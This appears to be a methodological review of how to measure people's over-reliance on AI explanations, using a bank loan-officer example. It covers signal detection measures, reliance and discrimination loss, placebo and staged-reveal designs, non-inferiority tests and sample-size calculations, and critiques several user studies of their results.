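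Of the five measures, acceptance of wrong answers is the closest to the usual meaning of over-reliance. It also includes eight mistakes the officer had made before seeing the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their text as blindly agreeing with incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only the right decisions that people changed to wrong ones and divides that count by all first disagreements. By that formula, the officer's over-reliance is 3/36, or 8%, instead of 55%. Anyone comparing over-reliance figures from two studies should check how each study calculated them.

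Researchers disagree about how to treat mistakes that the person and the AI both make. Ten of the studies in the review take the traditional approach and count them as over-reliance. Another ten use an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and leave them out, because nobody can tell whether the AI had any effect. The other two classify them as "detrimental reliance". The choice matters less in a randomised comparison with an answer-only condition, because the number of mistakes people would have made anyway should be about the same in both groups.

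The two relative measures, also from Schemmer and colleagues, show separately how well people use the AI's right answers and how well they resist its wrong ones. However, they require people to answer first without the AI, and they are often calculated from very few cases. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set of six. A person's relative self-reliance on one set could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and someone who got both of those questions wrong on their own had no score.

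None of these measures suits an answer that is a number. For that, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's answer divided by the distance they could have moved. An officer who first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 55% has a weight of advice of 25/50, or 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.)

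### Telling answers apart or just accepting more of them

Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. If an explanation raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance, it may only have made people more willing to accept the AI's answers. Signal detection theory separates that willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but none of the measures that Raees and Papangelis list comes from it.

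The theory assumes that a person finds each answer convincing to some degree. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. The person accepts every answer that is convincing enough to pass a certain threshold.

Let H be the share of right answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

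acceptance bias: b = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.5 for 69%, 1 for 84% and −0.5 for 31%. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A positive b means that they lean towards accepting. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign of b and call it the criterion, c.)

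Suppose an officer without explanations accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1 and b is 0. With explanations, the officer accepts 84% and 50%. d′ is still 1, so the officer is no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The officer has only lowered the threshold for accepting an answer, which raises b to 0.5. A developer could still advertise the 15-point rise for right answers, or a critic could point to the 19-point rise for wrong ones.

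These formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally, which researchers can't confirm from one pair of percentages. The formulas also fail when someone accepts all or none of the answers, because z is then infinite. This happens often if each person sees only a few answers. Researchers can pool responses from a whole group, but if people's thresholds differ a lot, the pooled figure understates how well a typical person tells right answers from wrong ones.

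We also can't tell from sensitivity how many answers a person should accept. If the model is nearly always right and the officer can barely tell its wrong answers from its right ones, the officer should accept almost everything, and will accept almost every mistake too.

### Is it always a mistake to accept a wrong answer?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to counting every wrong answer that people accept as over-reliance. People have to decide before they know whether the AI is right, so a sensible decision can turn out badly. The count also gives equal weight to cases where the person and the AI had about equally good grounds and cases where the person's were much better.

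Different ways of measuring over-trust can lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who examine these people's mistakes often find that most came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, and conclude that they followed it too much.

Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the chance that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

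γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

One way to measure over-trust is to compare a person's reliance level, γ, with that of an ideal reasoner who sees the same case and must choose between the two answers. A person over-relies if their γ is higher than the ideal reasoner's and under-relies if it is lower.

Suppose an officer and a model disagree about whether to approve or refuse each of 100 applicants, so exactly one of them is right about each applicant. The model is right about 80% of the 60 salaried employees but only 30% of the 40 self-employed applicants.

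| Who decides | Times they follow the model | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the model | 100 | 60 |
| The ideal reasoner | 60, all salaried | 76 |
| The best anyone could do by following it 70 times | 60 salaried, 10 self-employed | 72 |
| The officer | 50 salaried, 20 self-employed | 62 |

The ideal reasoner follows the model on every salaried applicant and so accepts 12 of the model's 40 wrong answers, which is an over-reliance rate of 30% by the usual count.

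The officer makes 14 fewer right decisions than the ideal reasoner. Four of these are due to following the model 70 times instead of 60, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other ten are due to following it on the wrong applicants, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from choosing between the two answers case by case, which here is 76 − 60 = 16:

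reliance loss = (76 − 72)/16 = 25%

discrimination loss = (72 − 62)/16 = 62.5%

The bank could reduce the first loss by telling the officer how accurate the model is overall, but to reduce the second, it would have to help the officer see that the model does badly with self-employed people. An explanation that follows from the file and the answer can't improve the ideal reasoner's score, so the bank can use the same benchmark for officers with and without explanations.

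Guo and colleagues applied this method to the logic questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. In the fake-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal reasoner gained little from combining their judgments with the AI's. That experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

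They also looked at a study in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to following the AI as often as they should, without helping them choose which cases to follow it on.

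The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal reasoner is assumed to know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let it learn from the experiment's own results, so in effect it knew which questions the AI had got wrong, an advantage no participant could match. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark, in which the reasoner learned only from groups of similar cases. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't account for people who read an explanation and arrive at a third answer.

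### Five measures, one experiment

An experiment on written explanations shows how much the choice of measure matters. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but not easily check the answer themselves. The researchers gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges.

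Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and people earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and the third a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided rationale, in which another model argued that the answer was right. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

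Palod and colleagues focus on what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They did not calculate sensitivity or acceptance bias, so the last two columns come from applying the formulas above to their percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) | Acceptance bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
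| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that they significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Its own figures contradict this, because false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. People who saw reasoning traces accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. Only one-sided rationales raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points.

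In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only group's high figure to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, which made it hard to judge an answer without an explanation. But the other groups came from the same pool and should have known no more on average. If they judged the answers better, the most likely reason, apart from chance, is that the explanations helped them.

False trust is also hard to compare between studies because it depends on how often the AI is right. If the people in the answer-only group had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their false trust would have been 9% instead of 47%.

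People who saw reasoning traces judged the same share of answers correctly as people who saw two-sided explanations (60.4%) and had about the same sensitivity, although the paper's other main claim is that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. Traces and two-sided explanations differed mainly in acceptance bias. People who saw traces were more willing to accept an answer than people who saw no explanation, while people who saw both sides were about as willing as those who saw none.

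Whether that caution is useful depends on how often the AI is right. If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, people with traces would judge 69% of its answers correctly, and people with two-sided explanations would judge 65% correctly. Someone who accepted every answer would get 80%. Guo and colleagues' reasoning implies that people who are this bad at telling right answers from wrong ones should accept nearly all of the AI's answers, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

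Two-sided explanations could still be a good idea, but this version may not have been the best test. The model could use up to 250 words for each side, so people had about twice as much to read as with a one-sided rationale. The case against an answer could also have little substance. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, it mostly listed errors someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that the solution contained any of them. Objections like these could make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

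Most of the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Each group made only 96 or 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if all of these were independent, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The 3.8-point rise with one-sided rationales and the 7.3-point fall with two-sided explanations are both within that margin.

The increases for right answers are larger: 14.6 points with traces and 13.6 with one-sided rationales. Their 95% intervals only just exclude zero, and would be wider if they accounted for each person judging several answers. The gains in sensitivity are also uncertain. For traces, the estimated gain over the answer alone is 0.42, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results, and their data are compatible with explanations having helped people a good deal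 or not at all.

The experiment also shows how self-reports can mislead. People said 83% of the time that the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided explanations and 57% for reasoning traces. A developer who went by these ratings would choose the one-sided rationale, even though another model had written it afterwards and people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

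When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But people rated a trace only after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. These figures therefore don't by themselves show that helpful traces lead people astray.

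### When people use only part of an answer

All of these measures assume that an AI gives one answer, either right or wrong, and that people either accept or reject it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these assumptions often don't fit language models. A loan officer might reject a model's recommendation but copy its account of the applicant's debts into the file. Or the officer might ask ten questions and settle on a view halfway through, so no single decision would show the model's influence.

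For such cases, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text ends up in a person's final document, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Researchers could also record whether people open the sources and ask follow-up questions. These measures work best together, because people may have checked the text they keep.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by results, so that someone over-relies if they use the model and don't get the outcome they wanted. This would work for questions with no agreed right answer, such as career advice, but it has the same weakness that Guo and colleagues found in the usual count. A loan officer who sensibly follows good advice would count as over-relying if the borrower later fell ill and stopped paying.

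Planting errors avoids that problem because the researchers know in advance what people should catch. A bank could put three false statements into an AI's rationale, such as a debt that isn't in the file, and count how many turn up in the loan officer's written decision. The bank would also need a version with only true statements, to see whether officers who remove the false ones are checking the facts or just deleting more statements of every kind.

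## Which study designs isolate the effect of an explanation?

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need groups of people who differ only in whether they see it. Any other difference, such as an easier set of cases or a second look at them, could also explain the result. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its model's rationales will make loan officers accept more of the model's mistakes. It can assign officers to groups at random, give every group the same applications, and vary only whether the rationales appear on the screen.

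### Four comparison groups

A full experiment has four groups. The percentages below are invented, and cover only applications that the model gets wrong.

| Group | What officers see besides the file | Officers' wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | 30% |
| Answer only | The model's answer | 50% |
| Placebo explanation | The answer and a text with no relevant information | 54% |
| Real explanation | The answer and the model's rationale | 60% |

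The explanation raises the error rate by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. Without the answer-only group, the bank would attribute the whole 30-point difference between the first and last rows to the explanation. The bank could still measure the explanation's effect without the officers who work alone, but it would miss that the answer raises the error rate by twice as much.

Comparison with the placebo group splits the 10 points into 4 caused by the presence of a text and 6 caused by its content. Rewriting the rationales can't remove the 4 points of harm that any text would cause.

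*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies used a group without explanations as their baseline. It describes a proposal to use a placebo group instead, to cancel out people's general liking for explanations. But if the bank dropped the answer-only group, it would miss any harm that comes from that liking, and would measure a harm of 6 points instead of 10 in the table.

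A placebo should look like the real explanation and be about as long. If the real explanation highlights words, the placebo can highlight random ones. For written rationales, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case. Its participants were language models, so the results are weak evidence about people, but the method would work with people too. However, a borrowed rationale may contradict the file. An officer who reads about debts that the applicant doesn't have may reject the answer for that reason. A true but empty sentence, such as "the model considered all the information in the application", avoids this problem but is easier to recognise as empty.

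Researchers also need to score people's work, because questionnaires may not distinguish a placebo from a real explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who solved puzzles were about equally satisfied with placebo and real explanations, but those given real explanations scored significantly higher.

### Mistakes included on purpose

The test must include applications that the model gets wrong. Otherwise, an explanation that made officers follow every answer would look like a complete success.

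The bank can find real mistakes by running the model on old applications. But it knows the outcomes only for people it approved, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) point out in the Dagstuhl seminar report *Explainability in Focus*. Those people may differ from new applicants.

The bank can also plant mistakes, for instance by making the model read a weekly wage as a monthly one. A planted mistake has a clear right answer, which real cases can lack. An officer who refuses a risky applicant has not obviously done anything wrong, even if that person would have repaid. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so it is safest to use both.

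Researchers disagree about how many mistakes to include. Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong, because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are rarely wrong, whatever explanation they see. Stumpf and colleagues suggest only 3 mistakes in 20 for a test with medical images, because people who see many mistakes may quickly stop trusting the system. The bank can address both concerns by keeping the model's real error rate and using more applications. To see about five mistakes, each officer would need to judge 25 applications if the model is right 80% of the time, or 100 if it is right 95% of the time.

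Every group should see the same AI mistakes, or one group may do better only because the mistakes it sees are more obvious. The visual-puzzle experiment described earlier had this weakness. But if everyone sees only a small, hand-picked set of problems, the results may depend on which problems were chosen, so Palod and colleagues also gave each person some problems drawn at random.

The bank should then analyse right and wrong answers separately, because an average gain can hide a loss on wrong answers, as it did in the drug-advice experiment.

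### Pay and instructions

Study participants who earn a flat fee can save time by accepting every answer the AI gives. Researchers might then conclude that an explanation persuaded participants, or had no effect, when participants hadn't read it. A bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to read it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI, most of which recruited participants online. Of the 88 papers that described what they paid, 47 offered a bonus on top of a base payment.

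The bonus must reward what the researchers later measure. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as a good loan earns. The bank should then approve only applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. But if the study pays officers for each correct decision, they should approve anyone with more than a 50% chance. Researchers who judged those officers against the 80% threshold would mistake a sensible response to the bonus for recklessness.

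*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how the researchers will score them and have some way to judge how likely each outcome is. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their groups.

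In an example from Hullman and colleagues, people decide whether to book flights with an AI's help. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. Those who see explanations follow more wrong advice, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out the best choice from this information. Comparing randomly assigned groups would still show that the explanations changed what people did, which is the main thing a bank needs to know, but not that people had reasoned badly.

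Some researchers also check that people read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted before they could continue. This kind of check keeps researchers from wrongly concluding that an explanation is harmless when people overlooked it. But it makes people read more carefully than they might at work, so a bank should test some officers without it.

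### Participants and preregistration

If the participants know much less than the intended users, the results may overstate the harm, because novices can't check the AI's reasons. The results may also understate the harm, for instance if an expert would accept a reason because it is familiar, but a novice wouldn't recognise it. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people who knew the field or worked with AI.

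*Explanation Navigator* (2026) collected usable responses from 316 people recruited online. Most (81%) had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit. People like these could stand in for a bank's customers, but not for its loan officers.

Researchers should also preregister the study, which means publishing their main measure, sample size and analysis before they collect data. Otherwise they can try several measures and report the one that supports their case. With five independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The measures in a real study are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but researchers can also raise it by choosing which participants to exclude and which groups to combine. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes preregistration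 and a baseline without explanations in its checklist.

### Separate groups or staged reveal

In a staged reveal, each person answers alone, then with the AI's answer, then with the explanation as well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a revised report, describes a version that uses visual puzzles. The design compares each person's answers across the steps, so differences in ability between people matter less, and researchers usually need fewer participants. It also shows at which step a person changed their mind.

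Its main weakness is that the explanation always comes last. By then, people have had more time and are seeing the case for the third time, and either could change their answer or their confidence. Researchers can't fix this by reversing the order, because most explanations reveal the model's answer. An officer who reads that the applicant's income is too low already knows that the model's answer was "refuse".

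A control stage with no new information separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second look. At the third step, the bank shows half of the officers the explanation and asks the others to review the same screen for the same length of time. Suppose acceptance of wrong answers rises from 50% to 58% among officers who see the explanation, and from 50% to 55% among those who only look again. The explanation then accounts for 3 of the 8 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues did not include this control.

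People who have already answered twice may also be reluctant to change their minds. A staged reveal could therefore understate the effect of an explanation that appears with the AI's answer, as it would on most officers' screens.

Many researchers use a two-step design called the judge-advisor design, in which people answer alone, get advice, and answer again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence. Guo and colleagues favour recording people's own answers first, because they need them for their comparison with an ideal reasoner. But in *More Isn't Always Better*, people saw the AI's answer and its explanation together at the second step, so the change between their two answers mixes the effects of both.

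The bank can combine the two approaches by having every officer decide alone first, then randomly showing some the AI's answer and others the answer with an explanation. This separates the explanation's effect from the answer's and needs no third step. If officers won't have to decide first in their real work, the bank should let some of them skip that step in the test, because deciding first can reduce over-reliance.

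### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the explanation had no effect. A small or careless study rarely produces such data, so the result is often "no significant difference" even when an explanation does a lot of harm.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the harm could be larger than a limit chosen in advance. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than an existing one. The bank would estimate how much the explanation raises acceptance of wrong answers, compared with the answer alone, and calculate a 95% interval. The explanation passes only if the whole interval is below the limit. The table applies a limit of 5 points to four possible results.

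| 95% interval for the rise | Significance test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to +14 points | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| −3 to +4 points | No significant difference | Passes |
| +1 to +4 points | Significant rise | Passes |
| +6 to +14 points | Significant rise | Fails, because the harm exceeds the limit |

The first two results look the same in a significance test, but only the second is evidence of safety. The third shows a real harm that the bank had decided it could tolerate.

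The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that researchers should base a safety limit on how much added risk is acceptable. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a year and the model is wrong about 2,000 of them, a limit of 5 percentage points allows up to 100 extra wrong decisions. The bank should decide whether that number is acceptable before it sees any results. If it can't recruit enough officers to test a strict limit, it shouldn't switch to a looser one that it can test. In that situation, the agency advises researchers to admit that the trial can't show what it was meant to show.

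*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a preregistered experiment with this kind of test. Two hundred people saw curves with a highlighted region and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that determined the AI's answer, depending on the participant's group. The test's limit was a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy, or two extra errors in 20 predictions.

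People were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct highlights and 62.5% with 85% overlap. The interval for the difference ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The loss was not statistically significant, but it could have exceeded the limit, so the researchers called the result inconclusive.

Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, and the interval excluded a loss of 10 points. This comparison could hardly have failed, because people in the 70% group were right only 54.4% of the time. Guessing would have given them 50%, so they had very little accuracy to lose.

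The European Medicines Agency uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Poor sensitivity makes researchers miss an effect in a significance test, but in a non-inferiority test it makes a harmful explanation look safe. If officers clicked at random, for example, the groups with and without explanations would get about the same results, and the explanations would pass the test if the study were large enough. The bank can guard against this by adding a group that sees deliberately misleading explanations. If even those don't increase mistakes, the test probably can't detect harm from ordinary ones.

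Lukassen and colleagues took another approach to null results. They treated a change in accuracy of up to about 5 points as no practical effect, then calculated the probability that the true effect fell within that range. In one comparison that showed no significant effect, the probability was 35%, far below the 95% they required.

### How many people does a study need?

Suppose the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted wrong answers from 50% to 60%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every judgment came from a different person, each group would need

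(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 judgments.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The expression in the second pair of brackets measures how much the judgments vary, and 0.1 is the rise the bank wants to detect.

If each officer judges five wrong answers, the bank needs fewer officers but more judgments, because a trusting officer tends to accept several of the wrong answers. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the number of judgments must increase by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each group then needs about 538 judgments, or 108 people. The next table gives the number of people for other cases.

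| Wrong answers per person | To detect a rise from 50% to 60% | To detect a rise from 50% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 per group | 1,562 per group |
| 5 | 108 per group | 437 per group |
| 10 | 73 per group | 297 per group |
| 20 | 56 per group | 226 per group |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Each added wrong answer reduces that number by less, and with this correlation, no number of wrong answers would bring the first column below about 39 people. The calculation also ignores differences between the wrong answers, so if all officers see the same five, the result may not hold for other wrong answers.

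Palod and colleagues had about 25 people per group, and Cohen and colleagues had 20 per group in their later experiments. In both studies, each person saw four wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, Palod and colleagues had about a 24% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, and Cohen and colleagues had about a 20% chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the figure would have to go from 50% to about 72% in Palod and colleagues' study and about 74% in Cohen and colleagues'.

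Studies like these are common. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey of 220 user studies, most of which gave no reason for their sample size.

If the explanation does no harm, a non-inferiority test needs about as many people as a significance test for a harm the size of the non-inferiority limit. Phillips notes in a talk on such trials that the usual sample-size calculation assumes no harm. With a 5-point limit, it gives about 440 people per group. But if the explanation raises acceptance of wrong answers by 2 points, which is within the limit, the bank would need about 1,220 people per group for the same chance of passing.

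A placebo group also requires many participants. To detect the 4-point difference between the answer-only and placebo groups in the invented example, the bank would need about 685 people in each. A bank that mainly wants to know whether its explanation is safe could leave out the placebo group and add one in a later study if it finds harm.

The bank should base its sample size on the smallest harm it would want to detect, because sample sizes from other studies are a poor guide. *Explanation Navigator* calculated in advance that it needed 53 people per group to detect what statisticians conventionally call a medium effect, but a bank can't tell from that label how many extra bad loans the study could miss. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which describes software for running such experiments, based its calculations on the results of an earlier study. It needed 154 people for a dataset about credit in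 Germany and 22,395 for another dataset. The second figure could mean that the data were noisy or that the groups hardly differed.

### Looking for effects nobody predicted

A preregistered experiment tests only for the harms its designers thought of. To find others, the bank can begin by asking a few officers to think aloud while they work through some applications. It might learn that officers stop opening the payslips once they have read the rationale, or that they copy it into refusal letters. Interviews afterwards can show what officers believe the model does.

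*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* shows that open questions can reveal misunderstandings that test scores miss. After the test, people described in their own words which pattern the AI used. Even with fully correct highlights, only 14 of 51 named the right one. Some people predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern. Two researchers independently classified all 200 descriptions and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussing the rest.

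Small groups are good for finding common problems but can miss rare ones. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* covers eight qualitative studies with a median sample of 11 people. With 11 people, a problem that affects one person in five has a 91% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects one in 20 has a 43% chance. Thinking aloud can also make people more careful than usual, so the bank shouldn't use think-aloud sessions to estimate how often officers make mistakes.

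In the main experiment, the bank can record many outcomes besides its preregistered one. Stumpf and colleagues list mental load, awareness of the situation, satisfaction, and efficiency, among others. The bank could add the time officers spend on each file, the documents they open, and differences between groups of applicants. But if it tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the explanation affected none of them, it would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

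Any unexpected result should be treated as tentative and tested again with new people, with that outcome named in advance. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues had not preregistered any hypotheses for their maze study of how obvious the AI's mistakes were, so they labelled it exploratory and reported estimates and intervals without saying which differences were credible.

### Reusable designs from Dagstuhl

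Researchers in AI and human-computer interaction met at Dagstuhl Seminar 25142 in spring 2025 to draft experiments that others could reuse. The report by Stumpf and colleagues outlines three, none of which the participants had run.

One proposed study tests whether explanations help experts improve a model that sorts images of tumours into five types. Experts correct the model's answers on 20 images, three of which it gets wrong, and a comparison group does the same without explanations. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it improves. With only three mistakes per person, detecting a 10-percentage-point change from 50% would take about 154 experts in each group. The proposal leaves open whether to tell experts the model's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. Giving the real accuracy is better, because an exaggerated figure could itself cause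 over-trust.

Another outline describes a study of whether people can judge the fairness of a system that screens job applicants. People in different roles, such as applicants and hiring managers, each see one of six interfaces and answer questions about it. The study checks whether they understood the explanations, but it relies heavily on how fair the system seems to them, so a persuasive explanation of an unfair system could score well. Researchers could fix this by including one system they know is biased and one they know is fair, and testing whether people can tell them apart. They would also need a group that sees no explanations, which the outline doesn't mention.

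The third outline, for hospital triage, is closest to the experiment the bank needs. Nurses must decide which of ten patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. Each nurse chooses alone, sees the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency, and chooses again. One group sees only the ranking. A second group also sees counterfactuals, which show what would have made the AI rank a different patient higher. A third sees the ranking and the facts that made the AI rank one patient above another. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong rankings.

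They can also measure how urgent the chosen patient's case was, since choosing the second most urgent patient is a smaller mistake than choosing the tenth. In an optional final task, nurses predict how the AI will rank new patients, which tests whether they understand it.

The outline doesn't specify how many decisions each nurse should make. If each made 25, each would see about five wrong rankings, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong rankings that nurses accept would take about 324 nurses across the three groups. Few hospitals could recruit that many, so several would probably have to run the same experiment and combine their data.

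## Do test results carry over to real use?

An experiment with hundreds of loan officers is slow and expensive, so developers often compute a quality score for the explanation instead, or replace the officers with online volunteers or simulated users. These substitutes can weed out bad explanations early, but there is little evidence that they predict what staff will do with an explanation at work.

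### Computed quality scores

Many developers score an explanation's correctness, also called faithfulness. One method removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's answer changes. A higher score benefits users only if they understand more as a result.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested this with the curves described earlier, whose highlights were between 55% and 100% correct. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% would have barely changed people's average accuracy, which was close to guessing at both levels.

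The averages also don't show how widely results varied among people given fully correct highlights. Fewer than half (23 of 51) got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many others did little better than chance. With highlights at 70% or 55% correctness, nobody got more than 75% right. Better highlights mainly allowed more people to work out how to use them. Some people may not have known what to do with a highlight. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting, not the curve beneath it.

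This would have been hard to detect from people's own ratings. When the highlights were 55% correct, 37% of people still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the highlights were fully correct. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and even then only weakly to moderately.

The paper also describes earlier studies of real explanation methods on images. One found no relationship between computed scores and how well people and AI did together. Another found that more correct explanations were associated with worse predictions on some sets of images. The methods in these studies also differed in how their explanations looked, so correctness may not be the reason for these results. A bank should still compute such scores, because officers can't judge faithfulness by reading. But a high score doesn't show that officers will understand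 an explanation or catch the model's mistakes.

### Guessing what the AI will say

Some tests of AI explanations ask people to predict the model's answer, but a loan officer rarely needs to do this because the answer is already on the screen. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this stand-in task gives the same results as real decisions.

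Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the stand-in task, 183 people saw each meal's actual fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations.

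| | Guessing the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more with similar meals than with ingredients | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred similar meals to ingredients | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A developer could not have told from the guessers' accuracy that showing similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. The guessers did prefer the better explanation, but a developer could hardly rely on that, because people making the real decisions preferred the one that left them with more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

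The researchers suspect that effort explains the reversal. People guessing the AI's answer have to study the explanation, while people judging a meal can skip it. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in that only the guessers knew the true fat content.

In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most of the guessers had. Talking through their reasons may have made them read explanations they would otherwise have skipped, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

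### Long runs of similar decisions

Even when volunteers make real decisions, they often make dozens in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether these long runs cause some of the over-reliance that researchers find. Forty-seven people read 50 short biographies and, with an AI's help, chose the profession of the person in each. The AI was wrong once in every block of five.

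Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted rate of accepting wrong answers rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. People were putting in less effort by the end, with time per biography falling from about 24 seconds to 10 for those without explanations.

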